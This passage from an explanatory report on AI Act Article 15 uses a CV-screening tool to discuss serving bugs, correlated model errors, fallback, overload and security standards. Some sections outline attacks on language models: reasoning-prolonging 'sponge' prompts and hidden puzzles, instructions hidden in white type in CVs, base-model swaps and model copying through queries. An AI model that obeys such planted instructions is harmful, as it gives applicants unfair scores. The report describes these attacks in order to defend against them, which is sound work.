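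This fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models. It then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient. Anthropic did not publish what share of requests the second or third bug affected.

### Why the evaluations missed them

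Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released them to small groups first. It says the evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also too noisy. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 benchmark questions right. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of those fail, the score drops by about 0.6 points. The score's standard error is about 1.3 points, so nobody could distinguish the drop from chance.

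At 16%, the same calculation gives a drop of almost 13 points, but only a test run on the live servers at the right time would detect it. Anthropic has therefore promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Users noticed the problem first, but their reports were confusing because the three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to its servers.

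Open-source serving software has similar bugs, which matters more to the CV company because it runs its own model. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 silent errors from vLLM and SGLang, two popular serving programs, and analysed the 70 that developers had resolved. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked valid but was less accurate. Gu and colleagues searched specifically for complaints about quality, so this figure doesn't show how often serving software goes wrong.

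In one case, a model running on vLLM had to add up a food order. It correctly worked out $15 for sandwiches, $3 for crisps and $2 for biscuits, but then added 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a total of $100. The same model gave the correct total of $29 on slower reference software. The cause was a mistake in how vLLM handled the model's attention, and developers spent months looking for it in the wrong places.

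The reference software can also help find such bugs. The CV company could run the same CVs through both programs before each update and investigate any large differences. Gu and colleagues automated a more detailed comparison of the model's internal calculations as well as its answers. Their system identified the cause on the first attempt in 80% of test cases, at an average cost of about $30 each.

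### When a supplier changes something

An application can also get worse because a supplier has changed something on purpose. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the software around its models:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium so that users would not have to wait so long. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
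- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

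Only the second change involved a bug in the ordinary sense, and it had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. The first was a trade-off that many users disliked. The third had shown no sign of harm in weeks of internal testing.

The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, which other companies use to build their own agents. Those companies' products could have got worse even though the companies had changed nothing. Companies that used Anthropic's API directly were not affected. Staying on one version of a model is therefore not enough to prevent such a decline if the supplier also controls the prompt, the default settings or the handling of earlier messages.

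Replacing a model with a better one can also cause a fault. Suppose the CV company rented a commercial model instead of running its own, and 1,000 applicants had scores spread evenly between 40 and 80. With a cut-off of 60, about 500 would reach the shortlist. If the supplier's next version ranked everyone in the same order but scored them four points lower, only about 400 would. The fault is that the company chose its cut-off for the old version. Neither version is defective, and the new one might do better on public benchmarks.

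The company could prevent this by testing each new version and adjusting the cut-off before release, but only if it knew a new version was coming. It could ask for advance notice in the written agreement that Article 25 of the AI Act requires between a provider and its suppliers.

### When the world changes and the tool does not

A distribution shift occurs when the data a system receives in use differ from its training data. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine whose images look different from those in the training data. The model works as before, but its answers may get worse.

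Suppose the CV tool comes within five points of an expert's score for 90% of warehouse workers and 70% of nurses. If nine in ten applicants in the company's tests were warehouse workers and the rest were nurses, the tool's overall accuracy was 88%. Then a hospital group becomes a customer, and half the applicants are now nurses. Accuracy falls to 80%, so the 88% figure in the instructions for use is out of date even though nobody has changed the tool.

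The correct score for a CV can also change while the CV stays the same. If a warehouse replaces its forklifts with robots, a forklift licence should count for less. A tool that learned from older scores will keep giving the licence too much weight, and its justifications will still sound sensible.

The fixed test CVs that help to detect tampering can also help distinguish a shift from a defect. If the tool now gives them different scores, something in the system has changed. If the scores are the same but recruiters increasingly disagree with the tool on new applicants, the applicants or the jobs have probably changed. Fixed tests alone cannot reveal a shift because they contain only the old kind of CV, so the company also needs experts to score a sample of recent ones.

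Article 15(4) probably covers at least some shifts in data, because it extends to a system's environment. Nolte and colleagues likewise match the Act's idea of robustness with a model's ability to cope with shifted or noisy data. It is less clear whether a new type of customer counts as an inconsistency in the environment or as a use of the tool that the company never intended.

### Two districts with equal crime

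A system can also cause the shift itself through a feedback loop, in which its outputs influence the data it later receives. Nolte and colleagues give the example of film recommendations, which change what people like and so change later recommendations.

A simplified example from policing shows the effect. Districts A and B each have 100 crimes a month. The police have ten patrols, and each records five crimes a month wherever it goes. By chance, past records show 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. A program allocates patrols in proportion to all past records, so it sends six to A and four to B. They record 30 crimes in A and 20 in B, which brings the totals to 90 and 60. A still has 60% of the records, so the program makes the same allocation the next month and every month after that, however much data the police collect.

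Under a more aggressive rule, the difference grows. Suppose the program always sends eight patrols to the district with more recorded crime.

| Month | Records in A and B, proportional rule | A's share | Records in A and B, eight patrols to the leader | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 90 and 60 | 60% | 100 and 50 | 67% |
| 2 | 120 and 80 | 60% | 140 and 60 | 70% |
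| 10 | 360 and 240 | 60% | 460 and 140 | 77% |

Under the second rule, A's share approaches 80%, although the districts have equal crime throughout.

Chance can also create the first difference. Suppose districts A and B each start with one recorded crime. Every day, one patrol goes to a district picked at random, with a probability equal to that district's share of the records, and records one crime there. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. A's share eventually settles near a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

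Testing the program against new records would not expose the problem. Under the proportional rule, it predicts that A will have 60% of recorded crime, and the prediction comes true every month. Dividing the records by the number of patrols would help, since each patrol records five crimes in either district. Adding data that don't depend on patrols would also help. If residents also reported 25 crimes a month in each district, A's share under the proportional rule would fall to 57.5% after one month and about 56% after two, and keep falling towards 50%.

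### Why a fixed model can suffer too

Article 15(4)'s rule on feedback loops applies only to systems that continue to learn, probably because such a system can change before anyone tests it again. A provider who retrains a model occasionally can inspect the new data first. Article 10 also requires providers to examine training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

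A loop can also form when the model doesn't learn. The patrol program uses the same formula every month, and only the records change. The CV tool could develop a similar loop with its weights frozen. Suppose an employer adds descriptions of its best recent recruits to the hiring criteria, which the tool fetches for every CV. Everyone the employer hired had scored at least 60, so the criteria increasingly describe the kind of people the tool already favoured. Applicants with unusual careers then score lower. The employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed, so it has no evidence that someone who scored 41 should have scored 78.

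Such a loop could still breach the general duty in Article 15(4), or Article 15(1) if it makes the tool less accurate. The company may not see the loop, because it runs through the employer's database. The company could use its instructions to warn employers against adding past recruits to the criteria. It could also suggest that they interview a few randomly chosen applicants from below the cut-off, which would give them some evidence about the people the tool rejects.

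## Redundancy, fallback and recovery

The CV company can't prevent every fault, so it also needs a plan for when one occurs. Resilience is the ability to keep or regain acceptable service after a fault. It differs from robustness, which means a disturbance such as a bad scan barely changes the score, and from reliability, which means the tool rarely fails. Suppose one tool fails once a year and takes 24 hours to repair, while another fails every month and recovers in ten minutes. The first is more reliable, but the second is more resilient and is down for only two hours a year.

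Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, as published on the AI Act Service Desk, uses the terms loosely. It requires resilience to faults, then lists "technical redundancy solutions" as a way to achieve robustness. Technical redundancy means having more parts than the service needs when everything works, such as a second server or model. The Act allows "backup or fail-safe plans" but doesn't define them. In ordinary engineering usage, a backup plan keeps the service running by other means, such as last month's version of the model or human readers, and a fail-safe plan stops it in a state that does little harm.

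### Whether two models are safer than one

Suppose two models each misjudge 1% of CVs. If their failures are independent, both misjudge the same CV 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01%. Now suppose that 10% of each model's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a column that the text extractor drops. The shared cause then spoils 0.1% of CVs, and each model independently misjudges another 0.9%:

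0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, or about 0.11%

Both models now fail together about eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A third model with the same weakness would hardly help, because all three would still fail together on slightly more than 0.1% of CVs.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes redundant systems fail together. Running the same model on three machines can expose a defective chip, because the other two machines don't share the defect, but it can't expose a backdoor or a serving-software bug that all three copies contain. According to *GURU* (2026), experience with digital controls in nuclear plants suggests that the main common-cause concern is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs.

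### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

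Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those.

In one shared mistake, some students testing whether three points lie on a straight line checked for an angle of 0° but forgot 180°. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so separating the teams had not been enough to prevent them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

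Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tested 48 programs in three languages and found 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs drew the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs by different agents and in all three languages.

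Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. However, more than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which a vote easily overrules. Sixty-eight percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Voting removed most individual mistakes, but the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each and never exceeded 419, which suggests that nearly all of them had the same mistake in common.

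In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in a broader experiment, in which 12 models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain expected from independence. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language.

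### Language models that make the same mistakes

The CV company would combine models' judgements rather than programs, but the problem is similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A buyer who picks the two best models on the market may therefore get two that make many of the same mistakes.

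The researchers also simulated hiring, using 20 models, 60 CVs and 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the share was about 20%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the figure does not measure unfair rejections. The result still shows that an applicant whom one model underrates can't count on another to correct the mistake.

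A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that failed usually picked the same wrong option, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

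Averaging scores has a similar limit. If the errors of *n* models have an average correlation of *ρ*, the average is only as precise as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between different small models that were making rough numerical estimates. By this formula, 30 of them are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

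*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often every model fails at once. A small example has two pools of three models and four questions.

| Question | Wrong in pool A | Wrong in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Model 1 |
| 2 | Models 1 and 2 | Model 2 |
| 3 | Models 1 and 3 | Model 3 |
| 4 | Models 2 and 3 | All three |

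In both pools, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair of models shares one error, but only pool B has a question that no model answers correctly. In Chen's test, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no system that picks one of their answers could have scored above 94.8%. With only 17 such cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

The company should therefore measure shared failures on its own CVs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that buying from different vendors is weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base models. The measurement goes out of date whenever a vendor updates a model.

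*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that measured errors can also help the company choose a voting rule when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If wrongly rejecting an applicant is worse than giving a recruiter an extra CV to read, the company could reject applicants only when all three models, rather than just two, score them below the cut-off. Disagreement between the models is still a useful warning of a possible error, even when their agreement is weak evidence that a score is right.

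A second supplier may not be an independent backup. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages on the same morning. ITPro reports that the three companies first acknowledged problems within about 80 minutes of each other. Grok's owner confirmed a failure at its Memphis computing centre that also affected companies using its computers, while OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed a common cause. A customer who planned to switch from one of these services to another could have found both unavailable.

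### Falling back to something simpler

A backup that works differently from the model is less likely to share its faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this argument for functional redundancy, and the same idea underlies the simplex architecture, which *GURU* credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the architecture's three parts. A high-performance controller does the normal work, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe. A simple, safe controller handles dangerous situations, and a monitor decides which controller is in charge.

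Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres per second and the safe controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Braking takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres, and the car travels another 10 metres if the switch takes half a second. The monitor must therefore hand over control while at least 50 metres of road are clear, even if the safe controller works perfectly. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can also return control to the learned controller once the system is safe and stable.

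*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that this arrangement gives the learned controller authority only while the conditions for safety hold. The controller itself is no easier to verify. For a car, the safety conditions include distances and speeds that sensors can measure. The CV tool has no comparable measure of how close a score is to being wrong. Its fallback is usually a recruiter, because a few simple rules, such as checking for a required licence, aren't enough to assess an unusual career.

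The company can choose triggers for human review that don't depend on the model's own confidence estimate. It could send a CV to a recruiter if the extractor returns much less text than the page contains, or if a second model's score differs from the first's by more than 15 points. If the scores of the fixed test CVs suddenly change, it could switch the whole tool to human review.

The model's own confidence is easy to obtain, but it is a useful trigger for fallback only if it tends to be lower when the score is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scores are badly wrong and the tool sends the 100 least confident ones to recruiters. If confidence is a good guide, those 100 might include 40 of the wrong scores. If it is no guide, they will include about five, as a random sample would. Chen proves that systems that pass uncertain questions to a stronger model have the same limit, since choosing questions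 by confidence is no better than choosing at random when confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. A fault can also corrupt the confidence along with the score, so that a damaged model gives 41 instead of 78 and reports near certainty.

Recruiters can fail as a backup too. If the tool handles 500 CVs a day and a recruiter needs six minutes for each, a day's outage creates 50 hours of reading. Recruiters who have spent a year approving the tool's scores may also be out of practice at judging CVs without them. The company could recommend that they score a small random sample of CVs unaided every week.

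A human fallback can quickly become overloaded, as happened with self-driving taxis in San Francisco. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

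The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's trouble during the power cut appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The power cut made many cars need help at once, so average demand was a poor guide to how many helpers Waymo needed. For example, if 20 helpers each answer one request a minute and 30 arrive, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front.

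### Failing safe and failing operational

A fail-safe system stops in a harmless state, while a fail-operational system keeps enough working to finish the task or reach safety. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned signals red when its two programs disagreed, since stopping the trains was safe. They also describe the flap and slat controls of the Airbus A310, which disconnected if their two programs disagreed for long enough. The controls could disconnect because backup procedures allowed the aircraft to keep flying and land.

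For the CV tool, failing safe means holding an application without accepting or rejecting it. The failure must also be visible. If the software records a missing score as zero, every applicant falls below the cut-off but the tool still appears to be working.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a fault of this kind in a model that scores how likely a visitor is to be a bot (Cloudflare, 2025). Visitors to websites on its newer software saw error pages. The older software showed no errors but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away many real people. The error pages were more disruptive but much easier to notice than the false scores.

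Holding job applications while the screening tool is down is safe only for a while. If a vacancy closes on Friday and the tool is not working again until Monday, the delay has the same effect as a rejection unless the employer extends the deadline or has people read the CVs.

Stopping a vehicle may be dangerous from the start. A car that stops in a fast lane can cause a crash, and one that stops at a junction can block an ambulance. The car therefore needs enough working sensors, steering and power to reach a suitable place to stop. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo eventually paused its service, had its cars pull over and brought them back in waves. Koopman thought it should have suspended the service earlier. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, a problem that remote helpers may struggle to solve if they treat each car separately.

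### When demand exceeds capacity

An AI application can also become unavailable without any defect, because it has more work than it can do. The overload can be accidental, such as a rush of applications on the last day of a hiring round, or deliberate, when an attacker sends inputs that take unusually long to process. Paragraph 4 of Article 15 most naturally covers accidental overload, while paragraph 5 arguably covers deliberate overload, because it includes attempts to alter a system's performance.

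*ReasoningBomb* (2026) notes that such attacks predate today's language models. Early versions, called sponge examples, were inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. Reasoning models are more exposed because a short question can lead to a very long chain of thought. If an ordinary CV takes 500 tokens of reasoning and a crafted one takes 20,000, 100 crafted CVs use as much generating capacity as 4,000 ordinary ones.

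*ReasoningBomb* surveys several methods from 2025 and 2026 for prolonging a model's reasoning. Some attackers add short phrases found by experimenting on other models. Some repeatedly reword a natural-looking prompt and keep the versions that produce the longest reasoning. Others put a difficult but irrelevant problem into documents that the application retrieves. An applicant could attempt something similar by hiding a puzzle in white type. A filter can easily detect gibberish attacks, but not those written in ordinary language. *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (2026) instead uses an assigned persona to prolong the reasoning, and tests this on five commercial and open models.

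Quotas should count tokens as well as requests, because 100 crafted CVs look like modest use if the company counts only uploads. The company can also cap the reasoning for each CV. A CV that reaches the cap should go to a recruiter, since a score from half-finished reasoning may be wrong. An attacker could then overload the recruiters by submitting many such CVs, which is a smaller version of the same problem.

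Load shedding means refusing or postponing some work early so that the rest can finish. Suppose the tool can score 100 CVs a minute and 150 arrive each minute. After an hour, 3,000 are waiting and a new one waits half an hour. If the web page times out after one minute, the tool produces scores that nobody is waiting for. If it postponed 50 CVs a minute, it could score the other 100 promptly. The company should store the postponed CVs and process them later, so that no applicant loses a place because of when they applied.

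Protections against overload can themselves cause outages. In June 2026, OpenAI wrongly rejected requests to its programming tool Codex with the standard "too many requests" response (OpenAI, 2026). On 23 July, a maintenance error at an infrastructure provider cut off traffic to one region. As service was recovering, the provider's automatic protection against flooding attacks dropped traffic in other regions, causing a second disruption, according to OpenAI (2026). Any automatic limit therefore needs an alarm and a quick way for staff to lift it.

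### Staged release and rollback

A staged release limits the damage from a bad update by giving it to a small share of users first. For the CV tool, the company could move one employer at a time to the new version. Dividing applicants at random would be unfair, because two people competing for one job could get scores from different versions. Before moving any employer, the company could run the new version in the background on real CVs while recruiters see only the old scores. If the new version scored everyone four points lower, comparing the two sets of scores would reveal it within a few dozen CVs.

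Rollback means returning to the last version known to work. This can take hours even when the replacement is ready, as it did in Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025. At 11:05 UTC, a change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in the file that lists the inputs to Cloudflare's bot-detection model. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit of 200 inputs, which crashed the newer software. The bad version spread quickly because Cloudflare sends this file to its whole network every few minutes to react to new bots.

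Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, because the network kept recovering and failing again and the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence. The network was unstable because only part of the database had the new permissions, so each refresh could produce a good file or a bad one.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but Cloudflare's engineers were not confident that the file was the trigger until 13:37. They had a good copy in place worldwide at 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06. Between those two times, a backlog of login attempts and repeated retries overloaded Cloudflare's dashboard. Making software wait longer after each failed attempt, with some randomness in the delay, helps spread out such a surge.

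A service can also fail again after a successful rollback. On 25 July 2026, an incompatible settings update disrupted ChatGPT and other OpenAI services for about 51 minutes. Engineers restored the old settings, but a bug prevented them from properly blocking the bad ones. An automated system reinstalled the bad settings about an hour and a half later, causing another 34 minutes of disruption. OpenAI has since fixed the bug and is strengthening its checks that new settings work with the services already running (OpenAI, 2026).

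A company that uses AI to score CVs for employers should store each approved version of its system as a complete set, including the weights, prompt, cut-off and serving software, and check its signature before restoring it. Restoring an earlier version doesn't reverse decisions that employers have already made. If a faulty version ran for three days, the company needs a record of which CVs that version scored, so that it can score them again and tell employers whom they may have rejected by mistake.

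### Rehearsing failure

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how a system responds. Researchers flip bits to study models, but a provider can also use fault injection to test its alarms, fallback and staff. After the July network failure, OpenAI planned more exercises in handling the loss of a region. The CV company could disconnect its model server on a quiet morning and time how long waiting applications take to reach recruiters. It could also install an invalid settings file on a separate test copy and see whether the tool stops, raises an alarm or silently gives every applicant a zero.

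Such tests reveal only the faults that someone thinks to try. Cloudflare's model used about 60 inputs, far below the limit of 200, so the limit may have seemed too remote to matter. A test file with 201 inputs would probably have exposed the crash. The CV company should also test disabling its main model and its backup together at least once, because a single fault could disable both.

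## How a provider can show that security is adequate

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity but doesn't set a limit on how many attacks may succeed. The CV company therefore needs an argument that its defences are good enough, and regulators need a way to check that argument.

### From "appropriate" to evidence

The usual argument is that the law can only require an acceptable residual risk, because complete protection is unattainable. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the provider has taken its measures. A provider who says this risk is acceptable needs criteria for "acceptable" and evidence that the system meets them. CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), the draft standard meant to support Article 15(5), follows similar reasoning and states that eliminating all cybersecurity risks is impossible.

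Perfect security is impossible for the system as a whole, because no test can rule out every backdoor and no known training makes a language model ignore every hidden instruction. But a provider can eliminate some particular attacks, and the impossibility of perfect security does not excuse failing to do so. For example, if the provider refuses pickle files, no pickle file can run code on its server.

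Deciding which residual risk is acceptable involves a value judgement. Someone could equally conclude that a tool nobody can fully protect shouldn't score job applicants at all. EU legislators chose to allow such tools under conditions, and Article 9 lets the provider judge which residual risk is acceptable, although applicants bear most of it. Suppose a check for hidden text costs €5,000 a year, and without it 50 applicants a year lose a place on a shortlist to someone who cheated. The check would look like a poor investment if the company counted only the €2,000 of business it expects to lose without it, but because the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, the company also has to weigh the harm to the 50 applicants.

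The company should also set its criteria before it runs the tests. If it finds that 4% of attacks succeed and then declares 5% acceptable, the tool could hardly have failed. Sometimes a code review is better evidence than tests. If a conventional program sends all emails, and only to the address in the applicant's file, a review of that program's code is stronger evidence than 10,000 failed prompt injections, because the address restriction also covers wordings that nobody has tried.

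### The sequence in prEN 18282

Under the draft, the provider first considers the system's circumstances, including its operational context and the assets that matter for security. The provider then identifies AI-specific vulnerabilities, the threats that could exploit them and the resulting risks. It selects measures, tests them and documents the work. It uses the results in its overall risk management, for which CEN and CENELEC are drafting a separate standard.

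CEN and CENELEC distinguish the environment from circumstances. The environment is the long-term set-up, such as the CV company's rented servers. Circumstances are short-term conditions that affect a risk, such as the rush on the last day of a hiring round. Risk combines the size of a loss with its probability, so a serious vulnerability that hardly anyone could exploit may rank below a minor one that any applicant could exploit.

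The draft organises security measures by combining the five threats in Article 15(5) with the five actions listed there: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. This makes a grid of 25 cells. A further clause covers threats to generative models. The draft also defines terms that the Act leaves open. Detecting means identifying an attack or attempted attack, whether during training or in use. Controlling means limiting the consequences of an attack over time so that the system can keep running at an acceptable risk. The grid is useful mainly for finding missing measures. For example, a company that had spent its whole budget on preventing hidden text in CVs would see that it had no way to detect hidden text that got through.

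Recital 76 refers to "malicious" third parties, while the article refers to "unauthorised" ones. The draft does not resolve this difference, because it uses "malicious" in its definition of cybersecurity and "unauthorised" in its introduction.

The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, such as the protection of servers and ordinary software, because other standards and established practice deal with it. This avoids duplication, but the draft would not cover the hostile LiteLLM packages or a stolen administrator password. Article 15(5) covers both, so a company that followed only this standard would show compliance with only part of that paragraph.

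The draft also allows for some techniques being less mature. If one is not "reasonably attainable", the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. For example, the CV company can't inspect the data used to train its base model, but it could restrict what the model can do and have recruiters read a sample of the CVs below the cut-off. That sample would probably reveal a broad bias but miss a rare trigger, and an honest justification would include that limitation. A provider could also use this permission to avoid expensive measures, so its effect on security depends heavily on how strictly regulators assess the justifications.

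### Where the draft stands

In May 2026, CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft to an enquiry, a period of public comment and national voting. In Germany the comment period ended on 15 July, according to the national standards body DIN (2026). The result of the enquiry does not appear to be public. The catalogue entry for prEN 18282 gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date.

CEN and CENELEC can publish a standard after a positive enquiry without the usual formal vote, under a decision they describe as exceptional and temporary (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If they do this for prEN 18282, the first version could contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

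A published standard gains special legal effect only after the European Commission has reviewed whether it accurately reflects the Act and then cited it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. A regulator who doubted the CV tool's security would have to show what was wrong with it.

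By late October 2026, only one AI Act standard had reached that stage, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption of conformity from EN 18286 covers Article 17. The standard could help the company show that it controls who releases a new prompt, but not that the tool withstands attacks.

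The Luxembourg government's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) listed EN 18286 as published in July, and the Official Journal cited it in October. If prEN 18282 takes about as long to go from publication to citation, it could have legal effect by spring 2027. But the drafters missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the Act's new dates no longer depend on the standards, so the provider will have to comply from 2 December 2027 even if the standard is late again.

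### A published standard without the legal effect

Companies can already use ETSI EN 304 223, a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to the UK government's code of practice on AI security and to guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes the standard's 13 principles, which cover AI systems from secure design to secure end of life.

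| | prEN 18282 | ETSI EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft | Published |
| Systems | High-risk systems under the AI Act; others may use it | Deployed systems based on deep neural networks, whatever their risk class |
| Conventional security | Excluded | Combined with AI-specific measures |
| Organised by | Threat and action | Phase of the life cycle |
| Presumption under Article 15 | Possible after citation in the Official Journal | None |

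The AI Act's high-risk category and the ETSI standard overlap but don't cover all the same systems. A CV tool based on logistic regression could be high-risk under the Act but would fall outside the ETSI standard because it has no deep neural network. A chatbot that suggests recipes would fall under the ETSI standard but would not be high-risk under the Act. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) also excludes academics who build systems purely for research.

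The ETSI document is a European Standard, but it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* notes that national standards bodies approved it, but the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the Act's standards. The CV company can still cite the ETSI standard as evidence of good practice, and an employer can require it in a contract. The standard also covers some of the conventional security that prEN 18282 excludes, and the company can use its last phase as a reminder to delete last year's fine-tuned weights once nobody needs them.

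### The CV tool from assets to tests

Suppose 200 employers use the tool to score 20,000 CVs a month. Strangers write the inputs, recruiters supply the training scores, and the base model comes from a public hub. These facts already indicate the main assets and who can reach them.

The company next has to rank its risks. It might guess that 40 applicants a month hide instructions in their CVs and that 5% of these attempts work, which gives two unfair scores a month. It might also guess that someone will swap its base model once in 200 years and that the swap will go unnoticed for three months. That would distort up to 60,000 scores, an average of up to 25 a month over the 200 years, which would make the swap the larger risk. But if swaps are ten times rarer than the company guessed, the average falls to 2.5, about the same as for hidden instructions. Because these guesses are rough, the company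 has reason to treat both risks as serious.

The grid does not prescribe the following entries, but they show what one complete row for each threat could look like.

| Threat group | Asset | Threat | Measure | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Scored CVs used in fine-tuning | A recruiter marks down graduates of one college | A second person rescores a sample from each recruiter | Add 50, 100 and 250 dishonest scores to a copy of the data and see which the check catches |
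| Model poisoning | Base model | A thief replaces it on the hub | The loader checks the developer's signature | Change one file in a copy and confirm that the loader rejects it |
| Evasion | Integrity of the score | An applicant hides instructions in white type | The software compares the extracted text with the visible page | Let a team that knows about the check try to get round it |
| Confidentiality attack | Fine-tuned scoring behaviour | A competitor trains a copy on the tool's answers | The company looks for linked accounts and unusual volume | Give a team 20,000 queries through many accounts, and measure when the alarm sounds and how good its copy is |
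| Model flaw | Scoring behaviour | Applicants exploit a bonus for capital letters | The software converts every CV to the same format | Change only the formatting of 500 CVs and compare the scores |

Each row needs more than the one measure shown. For the dishonest recruiter, the company could prevent the attack from having much effect by limiting any one person to 2% of the training scores. It could detect the attack through the second scorer, respond by taking the affected version out of service, and resolve the problem by retraining without that recruiter's scores. As a control, it could forbid rejecting any applicant on the score alone, which would limit the harm from dishonest scores that nobody has found.

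The draft calls for documents on circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and for instructions for use. The company could tell recruiters there to open the original PDF whenever the tool reports hidden text. The draft also links testing to life-cycle events. For the CV tool, a new base model or system prompt would be an obvious reason to repeat the tests.

### What a test result proves

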